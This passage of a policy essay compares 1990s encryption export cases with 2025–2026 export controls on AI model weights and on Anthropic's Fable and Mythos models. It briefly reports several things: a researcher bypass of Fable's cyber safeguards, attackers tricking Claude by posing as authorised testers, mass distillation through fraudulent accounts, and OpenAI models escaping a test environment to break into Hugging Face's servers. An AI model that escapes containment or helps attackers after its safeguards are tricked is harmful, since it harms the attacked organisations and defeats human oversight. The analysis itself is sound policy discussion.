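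Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. The court did not treat all software as expression and took no position on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. The government also did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate harm to national security, which might have justified a prior restraint.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to Hug's (1999) order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*. The 1999 opinion is therefore not settled law, though some people cite it that way. The rehearing never took place. After the government changed its rules again, the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein challenged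 the new rules too, but Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, said that she had relied on the government's assurances and had not decided whether the current rules were constitutional.

The appeals ruling that survived came from a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, who wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but that an electronic copy might need a licence. The district court held that the First Amendment did not protect the code. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He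 added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction. National security could outweigh free speech, but the government had to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. Martin did not say whether the government had shown this. He sent the case back to the lower court to examine the new rules. *Junger* therefore established that source code has some First Amendment protection, but it did not strike down any export control.

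### The January 2000 rule and its causes

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let programmers post publicly available encryption source code online without a licence or review, as long as they charged no fee or royalty for commercial products made with it. They had to send the government a copy or the code's internet address by the time they posted it, but no longer had to check where downloaders were. The rule also let companies sell products of any key length to most private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. It kept the restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. In October, another rule extended the exemption to free compiled programs (Federal Register, 2000). Under these rules, the 1991 release of PGP would have required little more than notifying the government by e-mail.

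The timing suggests that the lawsuits may have led to the new policy. The White House announced it on 16 September 1999, four months after the government had lost in the Ninth Circuit and while it was asking for a rehearing. In October, after the court had granted the rehearing, the government asked it to postpone the argument, according to the case index of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The new rule then permitted the kind of code that Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, and the Ninth Circuit never had to decide whether the old rule was constitutional.

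But most of the rule covered commercial products, which neither man was trying to sell. If the government had only wanted to avoid losing in court, it could have exempted source code and kept the other controls. The Bureau of Export Administration said it wanted to give American companies new opportunities in the world market and was carrying out changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls. Companies had also warned that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The bureau promised that American exporters would not be disadvantaged if that happened, and the October rule matched changes the EU had adopted by then.

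The foreign supply of encryption code had also become harder to dismiss. In his 1997 testimony, Karn said that anyone could download the code in Schneier's book from an Italian site. He also described SSH, a secure remote access program that Tatu Ylönen had written in Finland and given away with its source code. Ylönen estimated that it had hundreds of thousands of users. Karn was testifying for a bill to loosen the controls, so the government was also under pressure from Congress.

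Industry pressure and foreign competition probably explain most of the relaxation, since most of it benefited companies selling finished products. The lawsuits better explain the exemption for free source code, which earned those companies little directly. The bureau attributed the exemption partly to the growth of open-source development and did not mention the court cases. That omission is only weak evidence that the cases had no influence, because the government was still defending its rules in court and had good reason not to say that a lawsuit had changed them.

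## The comparison with AI model weights

The rules of 2000 largely ended the dispute over programs like PGP, but people have since applied its arguments to AI models. A model's weights are the closest equivalent to PGP's code. They are the numbers that training produces, and together with the code that runs them, they make up the working model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of these open-weight models. Others, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the models over the internet, so users never receive a copy.

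### Three claims made in PGP's name

Some commentators argue that export controls on software fail because files spread. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, cited the encryption debates when it told the US government that restricting open models would be ineffective. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) makes the same argument, using Zimmermann as an example. The Electronic Frontier Foundation draws a different lesson, that code is speech protected by the Constitution. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, stresses that controls burden law-abiding people first. *America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper, 2026), published in its newsletter, argues that criminals and hostile states would never have used the Clipper chip, so it would have weakened security only for honest users.

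The encryption controls did not fail as completely as the first claim suggests. Cody writes that the Clinton administration moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. Companies still needed licences to export most strong encryption afterwards. The rules did not stop PGP, but they kept American companies from freely selling strong encryption abroad for most of the decade. This matters for AI because companies make the most capable models.

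### Whether unreadable numbers are speech

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, and Mozilla led a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was studying open-weight models through its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The letter, published as the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), warned that export controls on AI models could damage economic growth, democratic values and people's safety. It also said that courts might find that controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment", citing the rulings that treat source code as speech.

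Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. He printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. He compared weights to object code, on which the appeals court in *Bernstein* had taken no position.

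He also thought the *Junger* court had defined expression too broadly when it protected source code as a way to exchange ideas about programming. He borrowed an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to teach someone how a new padlock works may be to hand them the padlock, but that does not make the padlock a form of speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so a test based only on whether an object conveys information would protect everything.

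Rozenshtein considered the objection that scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, is also unreadable but may still be protected. He answered that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. This answer is weaker than his point about readability, because people mainly used encryption source code to encrypt things, as the dissenting judge in *Bernstein* pointed out, and the majority still protected it. If weights differ from Snuffle, the difference is that nobody can read weights. Researchers who download weights to study how models work could reply that they use software to learn from the numbers, much as a seismologist does.

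Even if a court ruled that model weights are speech, the government could still restrict them. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

Rozenshtein did leave room for a constitutional claim based on users' rights. The government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though its object code is not speech, because people have a right to play it. Similarly, a restriction that stops people from using a model might violate their rights. In June 2026 EFF wrote that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools", which is closer to this argument than to the claim that weights are themselves speech. EFF accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. Neither EFF nor Rozenshtein cited a court ruling on model weights.

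### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules that Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) called the first export controls on model weights. They covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Developers would have needed a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world. BIS would normally have approved exports to a list of close allies and refused the rest.

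The controls did not cover published weights, because published software and technology fall outside the Export Administration Regulations. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in India, but not to publish them. In the PGP investigation, by contrast, the suspected crime was publication on a computer network. BIS may have counted on companies to keep their most valuable weights secret for commercial reasons. The controls also exempted any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one, so each larger open release could raise the threshold.

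The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also largely left remote access to models unrestricted. Under its conditions for approved foreign data centres, offering such access was "not prohibited".

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not say that weights were too hard to contain. Because the licence requirement never came into force, the episode does not show whether such controls would work.

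### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

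The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including several weaker Anthropic models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

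On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for named exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation usual for a new regulation. This letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

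Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A section of the EAR lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither obviously covered the department's order. The section on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Norwegians and Russians.

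On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back online the next day.

Cody takes the reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain the order, but the government got concessions from Anthropic in return. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised government testers expanded early access to future models. The order also took effect within hours. No order against Zimmermann could have done so, because PGP had been in circulation for 20 months when Customs first telephoned him, and he could not have recalled any copies.

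### Is a reply an export?

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order treated letting someone use a model as releasing the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to reconcile with the regulations. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology.

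BIS had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

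The government's best reply may be that distillation can carry much of a model's ability abroad without moving its weights. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison weakens if distillation is common. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even so, this would justify controls on mass harvesting better than a ban on a foreigner asking one question.

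Rozenshtein also suggests that a reply that helps someone build software for cyberattacks might itself be controlled, because the EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. This seems reasonable for a working exploit. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of reply, and it did not specify which controlled items the models would help anyone make.

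The theory that posting PGP counted as exporting it at least involved copies that reached other countries. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so the government needed an even broader definition of export.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later. As in 1996, it ended the dispute without settling the main legal question.

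### Copying and cost

Published weights most closely resemble PGP in that nobody can recall them. NTIA pointed out that people who have downloaded weights can share them even after a website takes them down. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. In 2024 NTIA recommended monitoring open models and reconsidering the government's approach if the risks crossed set thresholds, but a restriction imposed at that point could stop only future releases.

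Zimmermann's method of publishing code as a printed book would be impractical for a large model's weights. As an illustration, not drawn from any source, suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, printed as two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per page. The weights would fill 400 million pages, compared with about 6,000 for PGP 5.0. At 30 seconds a page, a scanner like the one the PGP volunteers used would take about 380 years to scan them.

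This matters little once people can download the weights. PGP's publishers printed its code because the law treated printed pages more leniently than disks. The 2025 rule exempted published weights whether or not they were printed, and people can send a file of that size abroad over an ordinary internet connection.

PGP was small enough to upload from a pay phone, but the size of closed weights does offer some protection. The 2025 rule would have required approved data centres to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights, with stricter conditions where a thief could extract the whole model within six months. Extracting the trillion-byte model above in that time would take a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second.

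The two cases also differ in production cost. Zimmermann wrote the first PGP largely by himself. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, has argued that frontier AI differs from ordinary software because it needs enormous investment. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues reply that the internet did too, yet its core protocols stayed open and companies made their money elsewhere. That is a fair answer to Ball's worry about who would pay for open models. But a government can give orders to a few companies with large data centres much more easily than to programmers with home computers.

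### Foreign supply

An American export order does not bind developers in China. One of them, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Stout, even sceptics rated the model about level with the best public models from early that year. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but adds that downloads don't show how many people build products with them. Foreign encryption programs had weakened the US encryption controls in the same way.

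But Chinese models may depend on American ones more than foreign encryption did. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. If he is right, tighter control of served models could slow the development of competing open-weight models. His claim calls for some caution, because Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them.

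Just Security says export controls can delay a rival but can no longer decide who leads in AI. This is a more defensible version of the claim that controls fail because files spread. If it is right, a control's value depends on what people do with the extra time.

### Harm and who bears the burden

PGP could hide evidence from detectives and messages from the NSA, but nobody could use it to break into a computer. AI models can be used to do more direct harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests.

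This changes how useful a delay is. Delaying a model that finds software flaws by a few months could give software makers time to fix those flaws, while delaying the spread of encryption mainly helped people who wanted to read others' messages.

The same abilities are useful for defence, so Coin Center's argument about the law-abiding has some merit. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues report that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, which would not process the attack code, so it ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The obstacle in that case was the companies' own safeguards, not an export rule. The June order did directly affect defenders by taking Fable away from American security teams along with everyone else. The exemptions of 26 June restored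 Mythos to some of those teams after two weeks.

By December 2026 the NSA was again trying to limit the spread of cryptographic knowledge. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause this work. Besides its 1990s worry about foreigners getting encryption it could not read, the NSA now has to worry about AI helping others break the encryption Americans rely on.

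The NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a first look at any significant findings, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.
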